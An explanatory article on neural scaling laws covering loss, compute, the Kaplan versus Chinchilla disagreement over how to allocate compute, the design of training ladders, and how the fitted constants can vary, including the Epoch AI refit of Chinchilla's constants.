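# How AI scaling laws are identified, tested and used in forecasts

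## What a scaling law states

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it is trained on, and the computing power used to train it. Researchers derive the formula by training a series of small models, measuring the error of each, and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to larger models that nobody has trained yet. Developers use these extrapolations to choose a design before they pay for an expensive training run, and forecasters use them to estimate how good future systems will be. The best-known laws concern language models, so most of the vocabulary comes from research on those models.

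### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its training text had about 1.4 tokens per word. $D$ is the number of tokens a model trains on, and $N$ is its number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

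To score a model, researchers take text that was not in the training set and average the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. This average is the loss, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The exponential of the loss in nats is the perplexity. A uniform guess over 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,257. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about the largest that Kaplan and colleagues trained, their fitted formula gives a loss of roughly 2.3. That is a perplexity of about 10, the same as guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Loss depends on how the text is split into tokens, so losses measured with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

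Training compute, $C$, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple approximation ties it to the other two quantities:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

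In this approximation, Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters of the table that turns tokens into vectors, because this gave cleaner curves, and ignored computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. The approximation also counts only mathematical work, so two runs with the same $C$ can differ a lot in money and time. For this reason, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) calls the count "logical compute" and separates it from the practical burden of getting the work done.

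### The curve and its floor

The standard form of the law for compute is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $E$, $A$ and $a$ are constants that come out of the fit. The second term is a power law: multiplying $C$ by a fixed factor always multiplies the term by another fixed factor, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it shrinks. $E$ is the floor, or irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. What remains above it, $L - E$, is the reducible loss.

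The loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. Many words can follow "she opened the", and the best any model can do is give each one its true probability. The expected loss is the entropy of the text (its inherent unpredictability) plus a term for how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, which is zero when they match exactly and positive otherwise. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses this decomposition to argue that the loss converges to the entropy rate of the data if training goes well, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpret their fitted $E$ in the same way. That interpretation is somewhat uncertain, because nobody has measured $E$ for natural text directly. Researchers estimate it by extending a fitted curve to infinite scale, and the estimate can also include other things, such as errors in the test data.

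On log-log axes, where each step means another factor of ten, a power law is a straight line with slope $-a$. If the loss has a floor $E$, the line is straight only after subtracting $E$. The raw loss looks nearly straight at first, then bends and flattens towards $E$. At any point, its slope is $-a$ times the share of the loss that is reducible. If only a third of the loss is reducible, the exponent read off the raw plot at that point is a third of the true one. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) reports that, in a simplified theoretical setting, exponents read off the raw error are smaller than those found after subtracting the floor.

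With no floor ($E = 0$) and an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, an 11% reduction. A loss of 3.0 falls to 2.67, and perplexity falls from about 20 to 14.5. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or roughly a million times.

This can be compared with a law that has a floor of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.15. With these invented numbers, the two curves start at the same loss with the same slope.

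| Compute, relative to the start | Loss with no floor, exponent 0.05 | Loss with floor 2.0, exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 2.13 |

At ten times the compute, the losses the two laws predict differ by about 0.03. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed moves the loss by roughly 0.02, so it would be hard to tell the two laws apart from one run at that scale. At a million times the compute, the two laws describe very different models.

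Papers differ on whether to include the floor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) subtracts a fitted floor when it plots loss against compute in several domains, but for language it shows only the full loss. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) states the law with a floor but fits a power law without one. Readers therefore need to know whether a quoted exponent describes the full loss or the loss above the floor.

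### Where the laws came from

The method is older than large language models. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) describes how researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories decided which handwritten-digit classifiers to train on the full database. Picking the best performer on a small sample is risky, because a classifier that does worse at 10,000 examples may do better at 60,000. So they modelled the test error as falling towards a floor as a power law, and the training error as rising to the same floor at the same rate. Adding the two errors then gives twice the floor, and subtracting them leaves a pure power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes. From three measured points, they predicted that a new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one at 60,000 examples. This justified three weeks of training, and the measured error agreed well with the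 prediction.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this on a much larger scale at Baidu, using about 50 years' worth of GPU time. They cut each dataset into pieces that grew by factors of about two, searched for the best model at each size, and plotted its error against the amount of data. They divided the resulting curve into three regions:

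- In the small-data region the model does no better than guessing. For image classification this lasted until about 25 images per class.
- In the power-law region each increase in data lowers the error along a straight line on log-log axes.
- In the irreducible-error region the curve flattens out at the floor. Hestness and colleagues saw this only in toy problems, never in their real applications.

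Theory at the time predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1 (ignoring the minus sign). Most measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, with word-level language models near the bottom at 0.066. Changing the architecture moved the curve up or down but barely changed its slope. For example, two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent in word-level language modeling. Switching the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, lowered the error of character-level models by about 5%, also without much change in slope.

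In that study, the exponent depended on the measure of error as well as on the task. The same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of the top five did. A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to the data's floor. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. The smaller model had run out of capacity, so its plateau would have been a bad estimate of $E$.

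A formula with both model size and data in it deals with this problem. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, proposed one whose core is a power law in data plus a power law in parameters plus a constant, with an extra piece to cover the region where small models only guess. They fixed in advance how the network would grow and left all other settings alone. On one image dataset and one text dataset they fitted the formula using models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and predicted the larger runs with relative errors whose mean and standard deviation were both under 5%. Hoffmann and colleagues later used the same core for language models:

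$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term is the penalty for using a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training on finite data. The law for compute follows from this one. Splitting each compute budget $C$ between $N$ and $D$ to minimize loss (the compute-optimal split) makes both penalties shrink as the same power of $C$, with exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. A poor split gives a worse curve of loss against compute, even with the same architecture and data.

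Kaplan and colleagues made scaling laws a standard tool for language models. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted separate laws relating loss to model size, data and compute, each for cases where the other quantities were not limiting performance. None of these laws includes a floor below which loss cannot fall.

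| What limits the model | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.84 |
| Tokens | 0.095 | × 0.80 |
| Compute, as spent in the actual runs | 0.057 | × 0.88 |
| Compute, adjusted for batch size | 0.050 | × 0.89 |

Compute has two rows because most runs used one fixed batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates of its parameters. That wastes some compute, so Kaplan and colleagues also estimated the minimum compute that would have reached each loss, and they recommended this adjusted version for predictions. Over a millionfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.057 reduces the loss to 46% of its starting value, while an exponent of 0.050 reduces it to 50%.

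The compute law was fitted over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in adjusted compute, the parameter law over six, and the data law over only a little more than two. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off at the top of these ranges, but they wrote that loss must eventually level off because the entropy of language is not zero. They also calculated a scale by which their laws would have to break down. Hoffmann and colleagues later disputed their advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

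They also admitted that they had no solid theory for any of the laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. There are now several candidate explanations. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) starts from the fact that a few patterns in data are very common and many others are rare, and argues that more resources let a model cover progressively rarer patterns. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to networks having to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. The first explanation places the cause in the data and the second places it in the network. The case for any particular law still rests mostly on how well it fits the data and how accurate its predictions have been.

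### Three claims that share the name

People say "scaling" for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The narrowest claim is that loss falls along a particular curve as someone scales up a single recipe. A recipe is one architecture, data mixture, optimizer and set of training settings, which stay fixed or change by a stated rule as the model grows. The evidence is a training ladder, a set of models trained with the recipe at increasing sizes. The obvious test is to train a larger model and check whether its loss lies on the curve. All the work from Cortes to Kaplan is about claims of this kind.

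A different claim is that, among models published by various organisations, those with more training compute tend to perform better. These models differ in recipe as well as compute, so the correlation can't show how much of the improvement is due to compute. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. By the $6ND$ formula, Megatron-Turing NLG took nearly one and a half times as much compute, but Chinchilla beat it on a large range of tasks. Supporting a claim about published models requires many of them, scored on the same tests under the same conditions, and some way to account for their differences in data and method.

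A claim that AI improves at a certain rate per year goes beyond a scaling law, which has no time variable. If developers increased training compute tenfold every two years, a law with exponent 0.05 and no loss floor would imply an 11% drop in loss every two years. If their budgets then stopped growing, the yearly trend would stall even though the law still held. A better architecture could keep the trend going without extra compute. A claim about calendar time therefore needs dated records of how much compute developers used and how much their methods improved, plus some reason to expect the spending and research to continue.

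All three can be about loss or about what models can do, but going from loss to abilities requires a further inference. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak hypothesis, that test loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as test loss falls. They argue that the weak one can be falsified by checking whether loss follows the curve, but the strong one can't be falsified because it never specifies which abilities will appear or when. They also call the weak version uninteresting on its own, which seems too harsh given how much money developers commit based on loss curves. But they are right that a good fit to the loss doesn't settle what models will be able to do. Different scaling claims are also easy to confuse. Their paper cites the exponents of Hestness and colleagues as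 a relation between loss and compute, but the experiments measured error against the amount of training data.

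## Designing the training runs behind a scaling law

The exponents in a scaling law depend on how researchers set up their training runs as well as on the models. In the best-known case, two groups disagreed about how to spend extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters for a compute budget $C$ grows as about $C^{0.73}$, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about $C^{0.5}$. Both groups trained transformers on large text datasets and got power laws that fitted well. Most of the gap between their exponents comes from seemingly minor choices in how they designed the training runs.

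### Building the ladder

A ladder starts with a list of model sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times the one before. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) went from about 4 million to 268 million in six doublings. A model can grow by getting wider (longer vectors inside each layer) or deeper (more layers). Testing every shape at every size would take too much compute, but shape matters little. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 very wide layers and one with 48 narrower layers had losses within 3% of each other. The 2024 and 2026 ladders both keep the ratio of width to depth between 32 and 64.

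Each model size then needs several token budgets, because one budget per size wouldn't show whether a smaller model trained for longer would have done better. Training once and recording the loss at intermediate points takes less compute than a separate run for each budget, but whether those losses are comparable to the final losses of shorter runs depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the parameters. The learning rate usually rises from near zero during a warm-up period, then falls along a cosine curve until the run ends. This fall lowers the loss, so a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than it would have at the end of a shorter one. When Hoffmann and colleagues selected the best point for each amount of compute, every one came from the last 15% of a run.

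Training a separate model for every budget avoids this problem but takes more compute. For Porian and colleagues, it doubled the total from $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ to $3.0 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Lourie and colleagues compromise by holding the learning rate constant after warm-up, saving the model at each eighth of the run, and running a short learning-rate decay from each saved copy. This works out to eight finished models for a little over twice the compute of the main run, compared with more than five times if each were trained separately.

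The optimizer's settings also need tuning, and the best values change with model size. Porian and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the best values, and used those to choose settings for larger models. They also had to tune $\beta_2$, which controls how many past updates the optimizer averages over, because the usual value of 0.95 worked badly with small batches. This sweep used more compute than one of their basic scaling experiments. They later calculated that models of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings with about a fourteenth of the compute. All of this still takes little compute compared with the runs that developers want to plan. One basic experiment used less than a three-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

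Finally, researchers keep only the best run for each compute budget. The law is meant to describe the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can reach, and an average over good and bad settings would mostly reflect how well the researchers had tuned the models. One way to find the best runs is to plot all the training curves against compute and follow their lower edge. Hoffmann and colleagues read off the best model size at 1,500 points along this edge and found that it grew as compute to the power of 0.50.

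### Comparing models at a fixed budget

The IsoFLOP method is a more direct way to find how best to divide compute between model size and training data. Researchers fix a compute budget $C$, train models of several sizes $N$ on $D = C/(6N)$ tokens each, and plot the final loss against size. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models have too little capacity and larger ones are trained on too little text.

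The formula from the previous section, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, shows what such a curve looks like. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list constants for it from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the original fit. With those constants and a budget of $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, the losses come out as follows:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
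|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 500 billion | 2,500 | 2.55 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 | 2.37 |
| 2.2 billion | 45 billion | 20 | 2.35 |
| 5 billion | 20 billion | 4 | 2.38 |
| 25 billion | 4 billion | 0.16 | 2.57 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models at nine budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, with a schedule matched to each run's token count. They fitted a parabola to each budget's curve of loss against model size, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law through the nine best sizes. The exponent was 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. Instead of fitting a parabola, Porian and colleagues interpolated each curve many times with random noise added, which gave an error bar for each minimum. They then gave less weight to the more uncertain minima in the final fit.

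Loss changes very little near the best model size. In the table, a model that is too large or too small by a factor of 2.2 has a loss only about 0.02 above the minimum, roughly the difference Kaplan and colleagues expected from changing the random seed. Developers can therefore miss the best size by a factor of two with little effect on loss. But this flatness makes the exponent harder to estimate, because a small distortion in the losses can move the minimum a long way. If the distortion is worse at small compute budgets than at large ones, it changes the slope of the line through the minima, and therefore the estimated exponent.

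### The disagreement over model size

If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 155 times larger, trained on 6.5 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.5, model size and token count both grow about 32-fold. Kaplan and colleagues' advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher, a later model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on about one token per parameter.

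Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by spending Gopher's compute budget on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, though Chinchilla also had a better optimizer. Because both models used the same budget, the comparison is only weak evidence about the exponent, and the main evidence for 0.5 is the ladder of training runs.

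Chinchilla's rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter applies only to getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers train smaller models on many more tokens when they also care about the cost of running them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, who had used one long schedule of about 131 billion tokens for most runs. The losses read off early in those runs were therefore too high, which made training on less data look worse than it should. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a version of this explanation, attributing the error to models that had not converged. That can't be right as stated, because compute-optimal training stops short of convergence under either group's exponents.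 The schedule is a more plausible cause, but two groups tested it and found that it explains little of the disagreement.

Pearce and Song attribute the higher exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found mostly to their parameter count, which leaves out the vocabulary tables that turn tokens into vectors. These tables are a small share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a tiny one's. They also grow slowly, roughly as the cube root of the rest of the model. By the formula Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla models, going from 1 million to 10 million parameters outside the tables raises the total only about 3.5-fold. The same change in a model therefore looks much larger on the Kaplan count, which raises the exponent.

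"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" tested whether the difference in how parameters were counted could explain the gap between the two studies' exponents. It used the Chinchilla loss formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering the range of sizes in the Kaplan study. Analysing these curves with the Kaplan count, which leaves out the embedding tables, gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which published constants were used. The paper also reports runs of five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without the embedding tables. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect. The exponent rose from 0.46 with one cosine run per model to 0.49 with six runs of different lengths, the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted.

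Porian and colleagues rebuilt the Kaplan setup with real training runs, more than 900 in all, and corrected it one step at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text:

| Setup, with each correction added to the last | Exponent for model size | Range of optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
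| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each budget | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer by size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

A second dataset gave nearly the same sequence, ending at 0.52. The output layer turns the network's final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out underestimates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

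Kaplan and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens to reach 20 tokens per parameter, at which point its learning rate would still be at about 6% of the peak. Small models therefore had to train on far more text than they should have needed, just to finish the warm-up. This stopped mattering as budgets grew, so the optimal number of tokens seemed to grow slowly and the optimal model size seemed to grow fast. The batch size of half a million tokens caused a similar problem, because it gave the smallest models only a few hundred updates.

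The two explanations overlap but differ in how much of the gap they attribute to each cause. The starting point of 0.84 corresponds to the raw exponent of 0.88 in the Kaplan study, which Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for batch size to get their recommended 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old parameter count and the long warm-up, they got 0.72. On their evidence, then, counting and warm-up together account for the gap between 0.73 and 0.5. Pearce and Song can produce the whole gap from counting alone, without any contribution from warm-up.

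The step-by-step experiments are more convincing on this point. The simulation takes a formula fitted to models with tens of millions of parameters or more and applies it to models with as few as 790 parameters, where nobody had checked it. The tiny real models do support the counting explanation, but Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute. One weakness of their breakdown is that the size of each step may depend on the order of the corrections. They also tuned the optimizer at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's rule favours, though they estimated that this made little difference.

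An exponent of 0.5 is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the optimal model size grow more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so their power law may still recommend models that are too large. Porian and colleagues note that the developer DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on one dataset and attributed this to the quality of the text. They found 0.52 themselves on the same dataset, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data.

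### How small the models can be

All these problems are worst in small models, but a ladder relies on small models to keep its cost down. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found scaling laws unreliable when they were fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer. They think the real problem is too little tuning.

They fitted their laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to choose between methods, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. That model took roughly 64 times the compute of the largest one in the fit. At every size they drew seven settings at random, including learning rate, batch size and length of warm-up, with more than 800 combinations at each of the four fitting sizes. They could then check what someone would have found with fewer tries:

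- With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible.
- With 16, the losses were still too noisy for a reliable fit.
- With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly.
- With 256, it was accurate.

Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million (bits per character is the loss restated so that the choice of tokens doesn't affect it). Lourie and colleagues also estimate $\gamma$, the number of independent directions in the space of settings that matter near the optimum. Ignoring random noise, the gap between the best of $M$ random tries and the true optimum shrinks as $M^{-2/\gamma}$. Going from 16 tries to 256 therefore cuts the gap to a quarter if $\gamma = 4$, and to a 256th if $\gamma = 1$. Their estimates of $\gamma$ fall towards one as models grow, so large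 models need far less searching.

Poor tuning distorts a prediction most when it affects the smallest or largest models in the ladder. Lourie and colleagues derive this for a straight line fitted on log-log axes. By their formula, with four evenly spaced sizes and a prediction three doublings beyond the largest, a loss 1% too high for the largest model raises the prediction by 1.6%, while the same error for the smallest lowers it by 1.1%. A ladder with badly tuned small models will therefore tend to predict too low a loss for the large model.

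The figure of 256 applies to a blind search over wide ranges, with learning rates spanning four orders of magnitude, and isn't a general requirement. Pearce and Song tried only four learning rates per model size and still got an exponent of 0.49. Researchers also need fewer tries if they start from settings that others have already tuned, as Porian and colleagues did.

Researchers disagree more sharply about how to count parameters. Lourie and colleagues tried six counts, with and without the vocabulary tables and the compute used by attention (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another). Each count gave a reasonable law, so they conclude that the choice makes little difference. Pearce and Song, by contrast, consider it the main cause of the whole dispute.

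Both can be right, because Lourie and colleagues test whether the fitted law describes the loss, while the dispute was about how to divide compute. Under the loss formula, with exponents $\alpha$ for parameters and $\beta$ for tokens, the optimal model size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. In the smallest model on Lourie and colleagues' ladder, the output layer holds about 3.2 million of the 3.5 million parameters they count. Across the four fitting sizes, their count grows about 9-fold, while a Kaplan-style count, which leaves out that layer, grows about 108-fold. A power law can fit the same fall in loss over the wider range if $\alpha$ is roughly halved. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal before, this raises the allocation exponent from 0.5 to about 0.67. The calculation is rough, but it shows that two ways of counting parameters can fit the losses about equally well and still lead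 to quite different allocations of compute.

Porian and colleagues saw something similar in their runs. The best losses from the Kaplan-style setup and the fully corrected one lay on almost the same curve against compute, because the poor training and the undercounted compute happened to cancel out. Similarly, learning-rate decay cut the squared error of Lourie and colleagues' predictions at 268 million parameters by 98%, but it barely moved the allocation exponent for Porian and colleagues. Calculating the allocation exponent from the well-tuned small ladder under each of the six counts would settle the matter directly.

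Careful tuning did not make the estimate of the floor reliable. Lourie and colleagues compared independent scaling laws, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, like the two invented laws in the previous section. Their floors also varied widely.

Whether two designs are assumed to share a floor can decide which one looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that apply normalization, a rescaling of the internal vectors, either before or after each block of the network. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the curves predicted that normalizing after each block would do better at sizes larger than any they had trained. With a shared floor, normalizing before each block was better at every size. They favoured normalizing before because it did better at the sizes they had trained and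 was easier to tune.

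## Fitting the curve and choosing its form

A finished ladder is a table with one row per training run, giving its parameters $N$, tokens $D$ and final loss $L$. Researchers can estimate the best model size for each budget from this table without a formula for the loss. To predict the loss of a larger model they do need one, and most use the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

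Researchers fit all five constants to all the runs at once. The result can depend on where the optimizer starts, when it stops and which formula it is fitting. Fits that differ only slightly within the range of those runs can differ greatly when extrapolated beyond it.

### The standard procedure

For any trial values of the constants, the formula gives a predicted loss for every run. The residual $r$ is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured one. Logarithms make the errors relative, so a residual of 0.01 means a prediction 1% too high whether the loss is 2 or 4. The Huber penalty then turns each residual into a cost:

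$$H(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.001, so the penalty squares only errors below about 0.1% and grows linearly for larger ones. A run that is 10% off adds about ten times the penalty of one that is 1% off, rather than the hundred times it would add if all errors were squared. This keeps a few failed runs from pulling the curve towards them. The total penalty over all runs, called the fitting loss, measures how well the curve matches the runs, not how well any model predicts text.

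An optimizer then searches for the constants that give the lowest fitting loss. The usual choice, L-BFGS, starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the constants to lower the loss, using the loss's slope and an estimate of its curvature, until further steps bring almost no improvement. The result depends on the starting guess, because the loss can have many local minima and each run finds only one. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the optimizer from a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values each for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\log E$ and six each for $\log A$ and $\log B$, and kept the fit with the lowest loss.

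A power law without a floor is a straight line on log-log axes, so ordinary linear regression can fit it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found this method very common. They advise against it because taking logarithms changes how much each error counts. A straight-line fit also cannot include a floor, which is probably the bigger problem for extrapolation.

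### The error in the Chinchilla constants

Hoffmann and colleagues did not release the losses behind their fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, four researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, recovered many of them from a published figure. Each dot in the figure represented a training run. Its position showed the model size and compute, and its colour showed the loss. The researchers read the coordinates and colours from the figure's vector file. Because the colour scale had 256 shades, they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01.

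This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, then applied the standard procedure to the other 240.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Epoch AI's refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
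| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The clearest differences are in the floor $E$ and the data exponent $\beta$. $B$ changes fivefold, but its estimate is so uncertain that this change alone is not statistically significant. For a model of Chinchilla's size and token count, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the refitted ones give 1.97. As models and datasets grow, this gap widens towards 0.12, the difference between the two values of $E$.

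One of the original fit's two faults was rounding. An exponent applied to a number in the billions needs more decimal places than most papers print. Hoffmann and colleagues printed $\beta$ as 0.28, but a comment in their paper's source file gives 0.2849. For a dataset of $10^{11}$ tokens, the missing 0.0049 makes the data term $B/D^{\beta}$ about 13% too large, which adds roughly 0.04 to the predicted loss. That is about twice the variation Kaplan and colleagues expected from changing the random seed.

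The other fault was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber penalties over the runs when they should have summed them. This doesn't move the minimum, but averaging over hundreds of runs makes the fitting loss and its slope hundreds of times smaller. The optimizer, L-BFGS, stops when improvements fall below a fixed threshold, so it stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this after the first version of *Chinchilla Scaling* came out.

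Rounding caused most of the visible misfit. The log-likelihood of the recovered data (higher is better) is 562 with the printed constants, 838 with the unrounded ones, and 880 with the refit. The gain from 838 to 880 is smaller but still far too large to be chance, and the refit substantially changes the advice on how to allocate compute.

Early stopping also explains some suspiciously narrow error bars. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of optimal model size, $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. To get such an interval, researchers resample their runs at random many times, refit the curve each time and see how much the exponent changes. If every refit stops close to where it started, the exponent barely changes. With the optimizer running to convergence, *Chinchilla Scaling* gives an exponent of 0.513 and an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. That refit used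 240 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the original precision would take 2,500 times as many runs as the refit used, or about 600,000.

The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods in their study. The mistake did not affect Chinchilla, but it affected later work that used the constants, including theories of why scaling laws exist and calculations that weigh training costs against running costs.

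The refit is sensitive to which runs are included. Putting the five excluded runs back raises $\beta$ from 0.366 to 0.452 and the floor from 1.82 to 1.89. This should raise the exponent for optimal model size from 0.51 to 0.57, but *Chinchilla Scaling* lists 0.512 for the fit to all 245 runs, which does not follow from the exponents printed beside it. Even without those five runs, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained on $10^{26}$ FLOP or more.

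### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Better optimization would have prevented the Chinchilla error, but it can't guarantee a unique answer. A higher floor can offset a steeper exponent, and a larger $A$ can offset a larger $\alpha$, so the constants that fit nearly as well as the best ones form a long, curved region. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts can vary within that region. They call this a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for quite different models explaining the same data about equally well.

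In their simplest example, they generated ten synthetic losses for compute between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, added 2% random noise and fitted the three-constant law $L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$. Two sets of constants fitted the data almost equally well, with fitting losses that differed by less than 0.12% and were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

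Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous. The underlying curve has an exponent of 0.47 at first and 0.33 after a break, so no single power law describes it exactly. The noise is also larger than the variation Kaplan and colleagues attributed to random seeds, which was roughly 0.02, or under 1% of a typical loss. The example shows that near-perfect optimization can still leave a wide range of forecasts, but not that this is common.

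The researchers used four real ladders of 81 to 149 training runs each: Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3, a set of models from Apple and an open project called Delphi. They fitted the five-constant law to each ladder with the standard procedure, using 3,125 starting points. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

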